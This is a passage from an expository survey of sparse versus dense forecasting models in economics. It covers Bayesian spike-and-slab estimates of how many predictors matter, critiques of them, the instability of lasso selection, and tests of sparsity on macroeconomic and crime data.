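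Shen and Xiu reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their setting, minimum-norm regression does far worse than forecasting zero, and its magnified loss grows without limit. The two results rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Weak-signal theorem | Factor theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation among predictors | Limited, with no dominant common factor | A few factors that grow stronger as the panel grows |
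| Combined predictive power | Falls to zero | Stays fixed, since the target depends on the factors |
| Predictors per observation | Any number that does not fall to zero, with an upper limit that depends on the signal | Must grow without limit |
| Standard of success | Beating the zero forecast | Matching a forecast from the true factors |

The correlation among predictors matters most. If the predictors are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and $p$ of them outnumber $n$ observations, minimum-norm regression recovers on average only a share $n/p$ of the signal. It also adds estimation noise equal to $n/(p-n-1)$ times the variance of the target's unpredictable part. It therefore beats a forecast of zero only if the signal has a larger variance than the unpredictable part, which means a true R-squared above 50 per cent. Adding predictors cannot remove this condition, because the noise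 and the recovered signal shrink together.

When predictors share common factors, the signal lies along a few directions in which the predictors vary a great deal, and minimum-norm regression recovers nearly all of it. The estimation noise still shrinks as predictors outnumber observations, at a rate of about $1/n+n/p$. With 120 observations and 1,200 predictors, the noise is roughly 11 per cent of the unpredictable variance, so the forecast would be useful if the factors explained a good deal more than that. With a weaker signal, a useful forecast would require more predictors.

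The two theorems also cover different uses of random predictors. The weak-signal theorem concerns minimum-norm regression on whatever predictors the forecaster has. Adding random columns and then discarding their coefficients is closer to ridge regression, which beats setting every coefficient to zero under weak signals if the penalty is strong enough. In the worked example with 500 observations, imitating the best ridge penalty would take roughly 2,000 random columns. The required number rises as the signal weakens and eventually exceeds the upper limit on predictors in the weak-signal theorem.

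Extra lags of the target variable do not substitute for random columns. Liao and colleagues prove that with $T$ observations, a minimum-norm autoregression with $p$ lags gives exactly the same forecast as one with $T-p$ lags. Each extra lag uses up one observation, so an autoregression with 90 lags fitted to 100 months of data makes the same forecast as one with 10.

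## Bayesian estimates of how many predictors matter

Whether a sparse or a dense model forecasts better depends on how many predictors matter and how strongly, which a lasso regression cannot show. A lasso that keeps eight of 130 predictors may have found the only eight that matter, or it may have dropped a hundred weak but useful ones. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, estimated the number of useful predictors directly, using a Bayesian model that allows any number from none to all. The estimates clearly pointed to a very small model in only one of their six datasets, on murder rates in US states.

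### The spike-and-slab prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the researcher looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, the posterior. Giannone and colleagues use the regression

$$y_t = u_t'\phi + x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ contains the $k$ candidate predictors, each with a variance of one, and $u_t$ contains the few variables that always stay in the model, such as the constant. The error $\varepsilon_t$ follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. The prior for the coefficient on candidate $j$ is

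$$\beta_j \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero, and the slab is the bell curve from which the non-zero coefficients are drawn. The inclusion probability $q$ controls sparsity, so if $q$ is 0.05, about one predictor in twenty has a non-zero coefficient. The parameter $\gamma$ is the typical size of a non-zero coefficient relative to the noise, so a small $\gamma$ means strong shrinkage. For a given set of included predictors, the estimates are those of a ridge regression with penalty $1/\gamma^2$. Ridge regression on all the candidates is therefore the special case in which $q$ equals one.

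Giannone and colleagues keep the two parameters separate because a method that can only drop predictors has just one way to avoid overfitting. It would choose a small model even if many predictors mattered, so sparsity "would emerge almost by construction". The lasso has a related problem, since a single penalty both drops predictors and shrinks the rest. With separate parameters, a model can keep all 130 predictors and shrink them heavily, or keep five and shrink them lightly, and researchers can use the data to distinguish between the two. The Bayesian version of the lasso would not allow this comparison, because it never gives a coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero.

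They choose a uniform prior between zero and one for $q$, which gives every model size, from no predictors to all 130, the same prior probability of 1/131. This prior is not fully neutral, because models with ten or fewer predictors together get only 8 per cent of the probability.

Few people have a prior opinion about $\gamma$, so Giannone and colleagues put a uniform prior on the share of variance that the predictors explain:

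$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2+1}$$

This links the size of the coefficients to their number. With 130 candidates and an R-squared of 25 per cent, the formula gives:

| Expected number of predictors | Typical coefficient ($\gamma$) | Equivalent ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 90 |
| 130 | 0.05 | 390 |

Without the link, the prior would unfairly penalize dense models by implying an unrealistic R-squared. If $\gamma$ stayed at 0.26 with all 130 predictors in the model, the implied R-squared would be about 90 per cent, which is far too high for monthly growth.

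The posterior has no simple formula, so it is approximated by simulation (Markov chain Monte Carlo). Each draw contains a set of included predictors, their coefficients, and values for $q$ and R-squared. Sets that fit the data well appear more often. A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the share of draws that include it.

### A check on simulated data

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew how many predictors were active, before applying it to real data. Each dataset had 100 predictors and 200 observations. Either 5, 10 or all 100 predictors were active, and together they explained 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the target's variance. The correlation between predictors was 0.75 for neighbours and fell with distance. For each of the nine combinations, they simulated 100 datasets and recorded the most probable value of $q$.

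When the predictors explained 25 or 50 per cent of the variance, the estimates clustered around the true share of active predictors, even when all 100 were active. When the predictors explained only 5 per cent, the estimates clustered at zero regardless of the true share. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence of sparsity when the data have little predictability.

They also ran a lasso on the same datasets, with a penalty set by a theoretical formula. The share of predictors it selected was close to the true share only when few predictors were active and predictability was high. When all 100 were active, it dropped most of them. The formula is designed for valid statistical inference rather than the best forecast, so a lasso with a cross-validated penalty might have kept more.

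The method still recovered the true share in harder simulations, where the errors had fat tails and a variance that changed with the predictors, and the non-zero coefficients came from a uniform rather than a normal distribution.

### Six datasets, one of them sparse

Giannone and colleagues then applied the method to six datasets that economists had already used for prediction:

| Target | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior of $q$ |
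|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Growth of GDP across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 countries | Highest at 1 |
| Yearly return on US shares above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | Nearly flat, slightly highest at 1 |
| Monthly returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Change in murder rates across US states | 284 | 576 | Almost all close to 0 |
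| US appeals court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Highest close to 1 |

The industrial production data come from FRED-MD and run from February 1960 to December 2014. The country data contain social, institutional and geographical characteristics from before 1960 that an economist might use to explain why some countries later grew faster. For the court rulings, the candidate predictors are characteristics of the judges, including gender, religion and political affiliation, and combinations of them.

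The murder data come from a study of whether legal abortion later reduced crime. The abortion rate always stays in the regression, and the 284 candidates are mostly transformations of a handful of controls, such as police numbers, income and beer consumption. One candidate, the square of income, appears in 65 per cent of the draws, another in about 10 per cent, and the rest much less often.

The yearly share returns allow no conclusion about sparsity. Their 68 observations barely changed the uniform prior, so the posterior's slight peak at one means very little. The estimates for countries and court rulings favour dense models much more clearly.

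### Thirty predictors, but no particular thirty

For industrial production, the most probable value of $q$ corresponds to 30 of the 130 predictors. But the included predictors change from draw to draw, and Giannone and colleagues found none that was systematically left out. If 30 specific series mattered and the other 100 did not, 30 inclusion probabilities would be near 100 per cent and the rest near zero.

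They suggest that overlap among the series may be part of the reason. If a good model needs one measure of consumer prices and ten versions forecast almost equally well, each version might appear in only a tenth of the draws, although every draw contains one of them.

Chi and colleagues cite this study to support the view that macroeconomic data favour dense models. For industrial production, it supports this view only partly, because models with about 30 predictors fitted better than models with all 130. The averaged forecast is still dense, because it uses each coefficient's average over the draws. Every predictor appears in some draws, so almost every average differs from zero.

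Clear patterns of selection appear if the researcher assumes a small model from the start. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), the three economists' summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that when they forced $q$ to be very small, the estimates consistently excluded many more predictors in all six datasets. A neat list of predictors from any method that allows only small models may therefore come from the restriction.

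### Why the posterior of model size measures forecast accuracy

The posterior of model size also measures how well models of each size forecast. Let $s$ be the number of predictors in the model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a size is proportional to its prior probability times the density that models of that size give to the data. Every size has the same prior probability, so only the density matters. The density of a whole series is the density of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

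$$p(s \mid y) \propto p(y \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, s)$$

Each factor on the right is the predictive density of one observation under a model with $s$ predictors, estimated only on earlier observations. The logarithm of this density is the log predictive score for that observation, so the size with the highest posterior probability is the one with the highest total score for one-step-ahead forecasts.

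Small differences in accuracy add up to large differences in probability. If one model size beats another by a total of 5 log points over 659 months, it is about 148 times as probable, although its average advantage is less than 0.01 log points per month.

This identity explains why a large model does not score higher just by fitting the past more closely, since each factor measures how well the model forecasts an observation it has not yet been fitted to. But the first few forecasts rest almost entirely on the prior, because they use hardly any data, so the prior affects the total. The calculation also ranks only models whose size stays fixed throughout, while a real forecaster would have to estimate the size along the way.

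### The out-of-sample test

Giannone and colleagues therefore also ran a conventional forecast test. For industrial production, they estimated each method on data up to December 1969, forecast the twelve months of 1970, added that year to the sample, and repeated this until 2014. The first estimation sample had 119 months, fewer than the 130 predictors. The test covers 540 months and uses revised data. For the country data, they estimated on a random half of the countries and predicted the other half, and did this 100 times.

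They compared 27 methods:

- Bayesian model averaging, which weights the forecasts of all models by their posterior probability.
- The same averaging over models with at most five or at most ten predictors.
- Ridge regression on all predictors, with the degree of shrinkage estimated from the data.
- The single most probable model with at most five or at most ten predictors.
- Six versions of the lasso, with five predictors, ten predictors, the theoretical penalty, or a number of predictors chosen by two-, five- or ten-fold cross-validation.
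- The same six selections followed by ordinary least squares on the chosen predictors, a procedure known as post-lasso.
- Nine versions of stepwise selection, which adds predictors one at a time and, in some versions, can remove them again.

Averaging only small models gave worse forecasts than averaging all models, except for murder rates. The loss in accuracy was close to what the posterior distribution of model size implied. Using a single small model usually gave even worse forecasts. Small models may have hardly any predictors in common, so choosing one discards the information in the others.

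The lasso, post-lasso and stepwise methods only occasionally did better than the full average, and then by a small margin. Their density forecasts were at a disadvantage because there is no accepted way to build one from a lasso. The *Supplement to "Economic Predictions with Big Data"* describes two rough approximations. One treats the lasso coefficients as the true values, and the other, for post-lasso, ignores the uncertainty about which predictors to select. Ranking the methods by the squared errors of their point forecasts avoided this problem and gave a broadly similar order.

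The differences in squared error were moderate. The scale of the chart for industrial production runs from 0.76 to 0.89, so the worst of the 27 methods had an error at most about 17 per cent higher than the best method's. For returns on individual shares, the methods were almost indistinguishable. In the court data, ridge regression got a good log score despite poorer point forecasts, because its density forecasts were wider.

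The test has no autoregressive benchmark, so it compares sparse and dense methods only with each other.

### The hindsight model

One comparison in the study seems to favour selecting predictors. For each dataset, Giannone and colleagues searched for the single model that had forecast best over all the test samples, using either the log score or the squared error as the criterion. Model averaging fell short of this hindsight model by the following amounts:

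| Dataset | Extra squared error of model averaging | Shortfall in average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 25.24% | 0.071 |
| Growth across countries | 29.35% | 0.097 |
| Yearly share returns | 15.95% | 0.081 |
| Individual share returns | 0.03% | 0.000 |
| Murder rates | 4.65% | 0.014 |
| Court rulings | 45.30% | 0.122 |

In the industrial production data, the hindsight model's squared error was 20 per cent lower than that of model averaging. This difference is larger than the one between the best and worst of the 27 methods that a forecaster could have used.

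Giannone and colleagues do not count this as evidence for sparse models, because the search used the test data. Nobody could have identified the winning model from any one estimation sample. They compare the search to choosing the model that best fits past data, so part of the gap is overfitting. For example, suppose a researcher tests 1,000 equally good models, and chance moves each one's average squared error independently, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The best of them will look almost 10 per cent better than the typical one. Real models share many predictors, so their chance differences are not independent, which reduces this effect, but a search like this can include many more models, which increases it.

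The hindsight model is not necessarily small, either. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many predictors it has, for industrial production or any other dataset. The search covered only models that appeared in the simulation draws from the full sample. For industrial production, most of those probably had around 30 predictors, since the posterior peaks there.

The comparison still gives an upper limit on what selection could achieve. A forecaster who could reliably identify the best set of predictors in advance would gain at most 25 per cent over model averaging by this measure, and probably much less after allowing for luck.

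### Does the answer depend on the prior?

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, repeated the analysis on five of the six datasets, leaving out individual share returns. They argue that the spike-and-slab prior itself pushes the estimates towards dense models.

Their starting point is that the posterior can include a predictor often and still give it almost no effect. In the data on yearly share returns, two predictors have inclusion probabilities of 46 and 44 per cent. In the draws that include them, their coefficients are close to zero and negative about as often as positive. A model with a coefficient of 0.001 fits almost exactly as well as a model without the predictor, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

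To test this, Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each dataset and re-estimated the model. The random predictors had the following inclusion probabilities:

| Dataset | First random predictor | Second random predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Industrial production | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Court rulings | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Growth across countries | 56.1% | 55.2% |
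| Yearly share returns | 71.0% | 48.4% |

Under a uniform prior on $q$, every predictor starts with an inclusion probability of 50 per cent. The figures for yearly share returns mainly show that the data are uninformative, as Giannone and colleagues had said. The country data are a bigger problem for them, because there they report a preference for dense models, and the random predictors still appear in more than half of the draws. But the random predictors ranked only fifth and sixth from the bottom among 62. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random predictors per dataset, so the exact percentages would change with another pair.

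The result for industrial production weakens one of the original arguments. Random numbers appeared in 12 and 21 per cent of the draws, and the average predictor in roughly a quarter. The method did not systematically leave out pure noise, so the fact that it does not systematically leave out any series is poor evidence that all of them matter. The uncertainty about which predictors to choose remains, as does the evidence from the forecast test.

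The same experiment favours the original study for the court rulings. The random predictors appeared in about 20 per cent of the draws, while 106 of the 138 real candidates appeared in more than half.

Fava and Lopes then replaced the normal distribution in the slab with a Student-t distribution, whose fatter tails allow a few large coefficients among many small ones. With four degrees of freedom, the fattest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production had inclusion probabilities above 50 per cent. For the court rulings, the count fell from 106 to 30. For the country data, the probabilities fell, but the ranking of the predictors stayed much the same.

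A model can include many more than seven predictors even if only seven have inclusion probabilities above 50 per cent. If the other 123 each had a probability of 15 per cent, the average draw would contain at least 22 predictors. With the original bell curve, most predictors of industrial production had inclusion probabilities below 50 per cent, yet the posterior for model size peaked near 30. Fava and Lopes write that the seven "could be interpreted as a sparse model", and the count supports little more than that.

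They explain the drop by saying that a fat-tailed slab puts less probability near zero, which distinguishes more clearly between including a predictor and leaving it out. This is not obviously right, because at equal variance the Student-t density with four degrees of freedom is a third higher at zero than the normal density. The explanation would work only if the estimated spread of the slab also increased.

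In a final experiment, Fava and Lopes simulated data with 68 observations and 16 predictors, only three of which had any effect. The original prior picked out the right three when they explained 78 or 46 per cent of the variance, as implied by the coefficients and noise levels used. At 28 per cent, it included two useless predictors in more than half of the draws. The fat-tailed prior avoided that mistake, but it included one of the three real predictors in fewer than half of the draws. It seems to favour smaller models whether or not the omitted predictors matter.

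### How the robustness checks bear on the reply

Giannone and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their simulations, they drew the true coefficients from distributions other than the bell curve in their prior, including the Laplace distribution, which has more mass near zero and in the tails, and mixtures with two separate peaks. The estimates of $q$ stayed close to the true values. They also report similar results on the real data when they replaced the slab with a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve. This check comes closest to the Student-t experiment because such a mixture also has fat tails, but they do not publish the figures.

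In another simulation, five predictors had sizeable effects and the other 95 had very small but non-zero ones, whose combined variance was only 2.5 per cent of the noise variance. The method still estimated that close to 5 per cent of the predictors mattered. It can therefore treat negligible coefficients as zero when there are 200 observations and enough predictability.

The two teams disagree partly because they use different summaries. In their simulations, Giannone and colleagues record the most probable value of $q$, while Fava and Lopes look at inclusion probabilities, which average over the whole posterior. If the data are uninformative, the posterior of $q$ spreads from zero to one, and the inclusion probabilities stay near 50 per cent even if the most probable value of $q$ happens to be zero.

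Comparing forecasts would give better evidence about which prior to prefer. The log predictive scores that rank model sizes could also rank the bell curve against the Student-t slab, but Fava and Lopes do not report them and ran no out-of-sample test. Their conclusion is milder than their title. They state that they do not contradict the original finding, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity without statistical evidence. They object that this prior cannot establish that such evidence is missing.

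Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, found a similar dependence on the prior in vector autoregressions, which forecast several variables from the recent values of all of them. They measured how sparse several popular priors were before estimation, then estimated the models on quarterly US data. The sparser priors produced sparser posteriors. No prior gave the best forecasts for every variable or throughout the period. Estimates of sparsity therefore need to be checked against forecasts, as Giannone and colleagues did for their own prior.

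### Highly correlated predictors

The supplement also shows that the method can go wrong when a few active predictors are almost perfect measures of the common factors behind a large panel and each inactive predictor is a noisy mixture of the same factors. A weighted average of many inactive predictors can then stand in for the active ones. In simulations of this case with a sparse true model, the posterior often peaked at high values of $q$ when the predictors explained 25 per cent of the target's variance. When they explained 50 per cent, the method still found the right share of active predictors.

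The problem disappeared when the active predictors were themselves noisy measures of the factors. It also did not arise when every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.9, because the inactive ones were then too similar to each other to reproduce the active ones.

Giannone and colleagues call these circumstances extreme, and they doubt that the result is a failure, since a dense model approximates the sparse one in this design. That defence is reasonable for forecasting, because the two models give similar forecasts, but it is weaker for someone who wants to know whether the true model is sparse. An R-squared of 25 per cent is well within the range of their applications, so only the near-perfect measurement of the factors is unusual. Total employment or industrial production might measure the business cycle almost that well, but the study does not check how close any series in FRED-MD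 comes.

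## Whether the selected predictors are stable

Near-duplicate predictors make it hard to interpret the short list that a lasso selects. The list is informative only if another sample, or an equivalent coding of the same data, would produce much the same list, and with economic data it often would not.

### Choosing between two similar series

Take two predictors with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95, such as two versions of the consumer price index, and scale each so that its squares sum to one. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the sums of products of each predictor with the target, and suppose that $c_1$ is the larger. With a threshold of $t=\lambda/2$, the lasso gives the first predictor a coefficient of $c_1-t$ and drops the second if

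$$c_2 \le \rho c_1 + (1-\rho)t$$

If $c_1$ is 3 and $t$ is 1, the right-hand side is 2.90. A second predictor with $c_2=2.8$ therefore drops out, although it is almost as closely related to the target as the first. In the table, samples A and B differ only in which predictor has the larger sum. The lasso threshold and the ridge penalty are both 1:

| Sample | $c_1$, $c_2$ | Least squares | Lasso | Ridge regression |
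|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8 | 3.49, −0.51 | 2.0, 0 | 1.08, 0.89 |
| B | 2.8, 3.0 | −0.51, 3.49 | 0, 2.0 | 0.89, 1.08 |

A gap of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. If the noise in the target has a standard deviation of one, the difference between $c_1$ and $c_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 0.32. Suppose both predictors have the same true coefficient, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ average 3 over repeated samples. The lasso then keeps both in only about 25 per cent of samples. In nearly all the others it keeps just one, which is equally likely to be either. The lasso selects the same predictors in two independent samples about a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 it would keep both predictors in about 75 per cent of samples, and with 0.99 in about 11 per cent.

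The forecasts from the two lists have a correlation of 0.95, even though a reader would conclude from sample A's list that the second series is useless and from sample B's list that the first is.

### Selection over three decades of US data

De Mol and colleagues' empirical results show the same pattern in a large panel. They used 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003 to forecast industrial production growth and the change in annual consumer price inflation twelve months ahead. They re-estimated each model every month on the latest ten years of data, so the predictors always outnumbered the observations. The data were revised, and the benchmark was a random walk with drift, which predicts only the average past change.

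For the lasso, they adjusted the penalty each month to keep a set number of predictors, between 1 and 75. For ridge regression, they chose the penalty on the data up to 1969, so that the model explained a given share of past variance, and then left it alone. The table shows mean squared errors as a ratio to the benchmark's for the factor and ridge settings that did best over the whole period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance:

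| Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, ten factors | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| Industrial production, ridge regression | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Inflation, three factors | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Inflation, ridge regression | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |

The lasso did best with between 5 and 25 predictors, and its errors were similar to those of the other two methods. The settings that made it most accurate also made its forecasts most similar to the factor forecasts. The advantage of all the methods came from the years before 1985. Afterwards even a heavily shrunk ridge regression beat the benchmark by only 2 per cent for industrial production and 5 per cent for inflation.

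De Mol and colleagues compared the roughly ten series that the lasso selected at the start of the test period with those it selected at the end. The two lists differed, but the series usually came from the same economic categories. Some, such as commodity prices, interest rate spreads and money aggregates, were familiar from small forecasting models. Others were sectoral or regional series, such as regional housing, that an economist would be unlikely to have chosen in advance.

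They suggest two causes, collinearity and changes in the economy. Comparing two dates cannot separate these causes, because the first and last ten-year windows share no months. They also conjecture that ridge regression and factor models, by using every series, provide a kind of insurance against change over time. The study's results give this little support, since the lasso forecasts about as well even though its selected predictors are unstable. Chi and colleagues cite the study for this combination of similar accuracy and unstable selection.

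### Recoding the same data

Recoding the predictors can also change which ones are selected, even in the same sample. Suppose 40 of 48 US states have the same average outcome and the other eight share a higher one. A regression with a constant needs an indicator for every state except one, the reference state. Eight indicators have non-zero coefficients if the reference is one of the 40, and 40 do if it is one of the eight. Least squares gives the same fitted values in both cases, but the lasso does not, because it penalizes the individual coefficients.

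The same thing can happen with macroeconomic series. If growth depends on the gap between long and short interest rates, a model needs one coefficient when the panel contains the gap, but two large coefficients with opposite signs when it contains only the two rates. Similarly, a forecast based on a single principal component is sparse in the components but dense in the original series. Giannone and colleagues point out that a researcher can always find a recoding afterwards that makes the model sparse, so asking whether it is sparse is meaningful only for a coding chosen beforehand. They chose the original series.

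Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter in published research. They study the estimated effect of one variable, usually called the treatment, in a regression with many controls. Two of their three applications use post-double selection. This method runs one lasso of the outcome on the controls and another of the treatment on the controls, keeps every control that either lasso selects, and then estimates the effect by least squares. The third selects controls by their t-statistics in the same two regressions.

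They changed only the coding, in ways that leave the least-squares estimate of the effect exactly the same. In data on abortion and crime, for example, the control matrix has 303 columns, nine of which are redundant. A researcher can remove the redundancy in about three trillion ways, and Kolesár and colleagues sampled among them at random. They also varied the point at which they centred variables before taking squares and interactions, and they regrouped categories. The ranges of estimates were:

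| Effect | Original estimate (standard error) | Dropping different redundant columns | Widest range from other recodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion on violent crime | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 | −0.239 to 0.107 |
| Abortion on property crime | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 | −0.193 to −0.011 |
| Abortion on murder | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 | −0.338 to 0.128 |
| Wartime deaths of white soldiers on semi-skilled work among Black men | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 | 0.401 to 0.685 |
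| Moral values on voting for Trump in the 2016 primaries | −7.778 (1.544) | −8.618 to −7.716 | −9.269 to −7.083 |

The property crime estimates vary by up to about four of the original standard errors, and the estimates for violent crime and murder can change sign. The voting estimates vary much less, and the effect of moral values is negative under every coding.

Sparse codings are also rare. Kolesár and colleagues proved that if a model has one non-zero coefficient, the chance that it stays approximately sparse after rotating the controls at random falls extremely fast as controls are added, and is of the order of $10^{-21}$ with 50 controls. Researchers don't choose rotations at random, so this figure is a benchmark and not an estimate of how often real codings fail, but it does mean that a sparse model needs an argument for its particular coding. In their survey of highly cited papers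 that used these methods, 76 per cent did not describe the coding.

### Two tests of sparsity

The choice among reasonable codings would hardly matter if all of them were dense, since the sparse method would be wrong under each one. Kolesár and colleagues therefore developed two tests of whether a given coding is approximately sparse. Both tests use least squares for comparison, so they need more observations than controls.

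Their Hausman test, named after the economist Jerry Hausman, compares two estimates of the same effect. Least squares is valid whether or not the model is sparse. The sparse estimate is more precise, but valid only if sparsity holds. When the errors have constant variance, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$s_H = \sqrt{s_{OLS}^2 - s_{sparse}^2}$$

Suppose there are 20 controls for every 100 observations. Under standard conditions, the sparse estimate then has a standard error 89 per cent as large as that of least squares, and $s_H$, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, is half the sparse standard error. The test therefore rejects sparsity at the 5 per cent level if the estimates differ by more than about one sparse standard error. Applied researchers often report a sparse estimate as a robustness check on least squares, but Kolesár and colleagues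 argue that a large difference is evidence against sparsity, not against least squares.

The residual test compares how well the two methods fit the data. Least squares on all the controls always leaves a smaller sum of squared residuals than the lasso. If only a few controls matter, the difference should be no larger than what useless controls can pick up from noise. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{RSS_{lasso} - RSS_{OLS} - \sum_i \hat\varepsilon_i^2 P_{ii}}{\sqrt{2\sum_{i\neq j}\hat\varepsilon_i^2\hat\varepsilon_j^2P_{ij}^2}}$$

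where $\hat\varepsilon_i$ are the lasso residuals and $P$ is the matrix that turns the outcomes into least-squares fitted values. The test rejects sparsity at the 5 per cent level if $z$ is above 1.645.

The crime data have 576 observations and 294 controls. If the noise variance is one and every observation has equal influence, least squares leaves a residual sum of squares of about 282 and a correct sparse model leaves about 576, a gap of 294. The gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so a gap above 322 is evidence that the lasso has dropped controls that matter.

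A researcher can apply the residual test to the regression of the outcome or to the regression of the treatment on the controls. The p-values for the original codings, in per cent, were:

| Outcome | Hausman | Residual, outcome regression | Residual, treatment regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Property crime | 82.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| Murder | 21.0 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
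| Semi-skilled Black workers | <0.1 | <0.1 | 34.5 |
| Trump vote relative to earlier Republican share | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Trump vote, 2016 election | 94.6 | <0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trump vote, 2016 primaries | 15.5 | 9.6 | <0.1 |

At least one test rejects sparsity for six of the seven outcomes. Running three tests per outcome raises the chance of a false alarm, but the smallest p-value for each of the six is at most 0.4 per cent, which is low enough to allow for that. For five outcomes, at least one test rejects sparsity under every recoding tried. In simulations based on the same applications, the tests rejected true sparse models about as often as they should, or less often. There is no theory yet of how often the tests detect a model that is not sparse, so a failure to reject is weak evidence of sparsity.

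These results concern estimated effects, not forecasts. Kolesár and colleagues expect coding to matter less for prediction, because a forecaster cares about average accuracy over many predictions and can measure it on held-out data, whereas an estimated effect can't be checked that way.

Their advice to use least squares unless there are nearly as many controls as observations does not apply to forecasting either. With 100 controls and 500 observations, the standard error of a single effect is about 12 per cent larger under least squares than under a correct sparse model. But a forecast uses all 100 coefficients, so the estimation error in each of them affects it.

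### The murder data in both studies

The crime data seem to give contradictory answers. The Bayesian estimate favoured a very small model for murder rates, while the tests reject sparsity. The two studies share 576 observations and nearly the same controls, but they ask different questions:

| | Bayesian estimate | Sparsity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Change in murder rates | Changes in murder, violent crime and property crime |
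| Controls | 284 candidates, with the abortion rate and year indicators always included | 294, including the year indicators |
| Question | How many controls help to predict the murder rate? | Do a few controls suffice to explain crime, and do a few suffice to explain the abortion rate? |
| Answer for murder | Very few | No rejection for the murder rate, clear rejection for the abortion rate |

The studies agree on the regression they have in common. Under every coding, the p-value of the residual test is at least 43 per cent for murder and at least 8 per cent for the other two crimes. The rejections come from the regression of the abortion rate on the controls, which Giannone and colleagues had no reason to estimate.

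That regression matters for estimating the effect of abortion because leaving out a control biases the estimate in proportion to the control's influence on crime multiplied by its association with the abortion rate. A control that predicts murder too weakly for any method to detect can still cause a sizeable bias if it is closely tied to the abortion rate. The same control would hardly matter for forecasting murder rates.

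The agreement is limited evidence of whether the true model is sparse or dense. If the controls barely predict murder rates, the Bayesian estimate would tend towards zero and the residual test would seldom reject in either case. Giannone and colleagues also obtained the Bayesian result with one coding of the controls, taken from an earlier study's replication files. The predictor they selected most often was the square of income, and centring income at a different point would turn that term into a mixture of income and its square.

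### Adding a few predictors to common factors

So far sparse and dense models have been rivals, but a forecaster can combine them. Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, study the model

$$y_{t+1} = f_t'\gamma + u_t'\beta + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad x_t = Bf_t + u_t$$

The factors $f_t$ are the common components of the panel, and $u_t$ contains what is left of each series once the factors are removed, known as its idiosyncratic component. For building permits, that is the movement in permits that the general business cycle does not explain. If $\beta$ is zero, this is an ordinary factor model. Substituting $u_t = x_t - Bf_t$ gives

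$$y_{t+1} = f_t'(\gamma - B'\beta) + x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

so the model becomes an ordinary sparse regression if $\gamma$ equals $B'\beta$ and $\beta$ has few non-zero elements.

To estimate the combined model, the forecaster computes the factors by principal components, regresses the target and every series on them, and applies the lasso to the residuals. Removing the factors should also make the selection more stable, because it reduces the correlation between predictors. For example, if two series each equal the same factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor, their correlation is 0.5, but their idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated. Two versions of the consumer price index would still be hard to tell apart, because they share more than the common factors.

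Beyhum and Striaukas test whether $\beta$ is zero. Their statistic is twice the largest absolute covariance between an idiosyncratic component and the part of the target that the factors leave unexplained. To find out how large it could be by chance, they multiply each month's lasso residual by a random draw from a normal distribution, recompute the largest covariance, and repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the results is the critical value for a 5 per cent test. They set the lasso penalty equal to the critical value it produces, so the researcher does not have to choose the penalty.

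In simulations with 200 observations and two factors, a 5 per cent test rejected the pure factor model in the following percentages of samples:

| Size of coefficient | One component matters, 200 series | One component matters, 1,000 series | Same signal spread over all 200 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 50.7 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 97.3 | 61.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 92.7 | 9.6 |

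A rejection therefore points to a few sizeable effects. A failure to reject says little about many small ones.

They applied the test to FRED-MD from January 1980 to December 2019, predicting each series from the other series one month earlier:

| Group | Series | Rejections at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | 44% |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 9 | 78% |
| Labour market | 31 | 68% |
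| Housing | 10 | 0% |
| Money and credit | 12 | 17% |
| Interest and exchange rates | 19 | 74% |
| Prices | 20 | 65% |
| Stock market | 3 | 0% |

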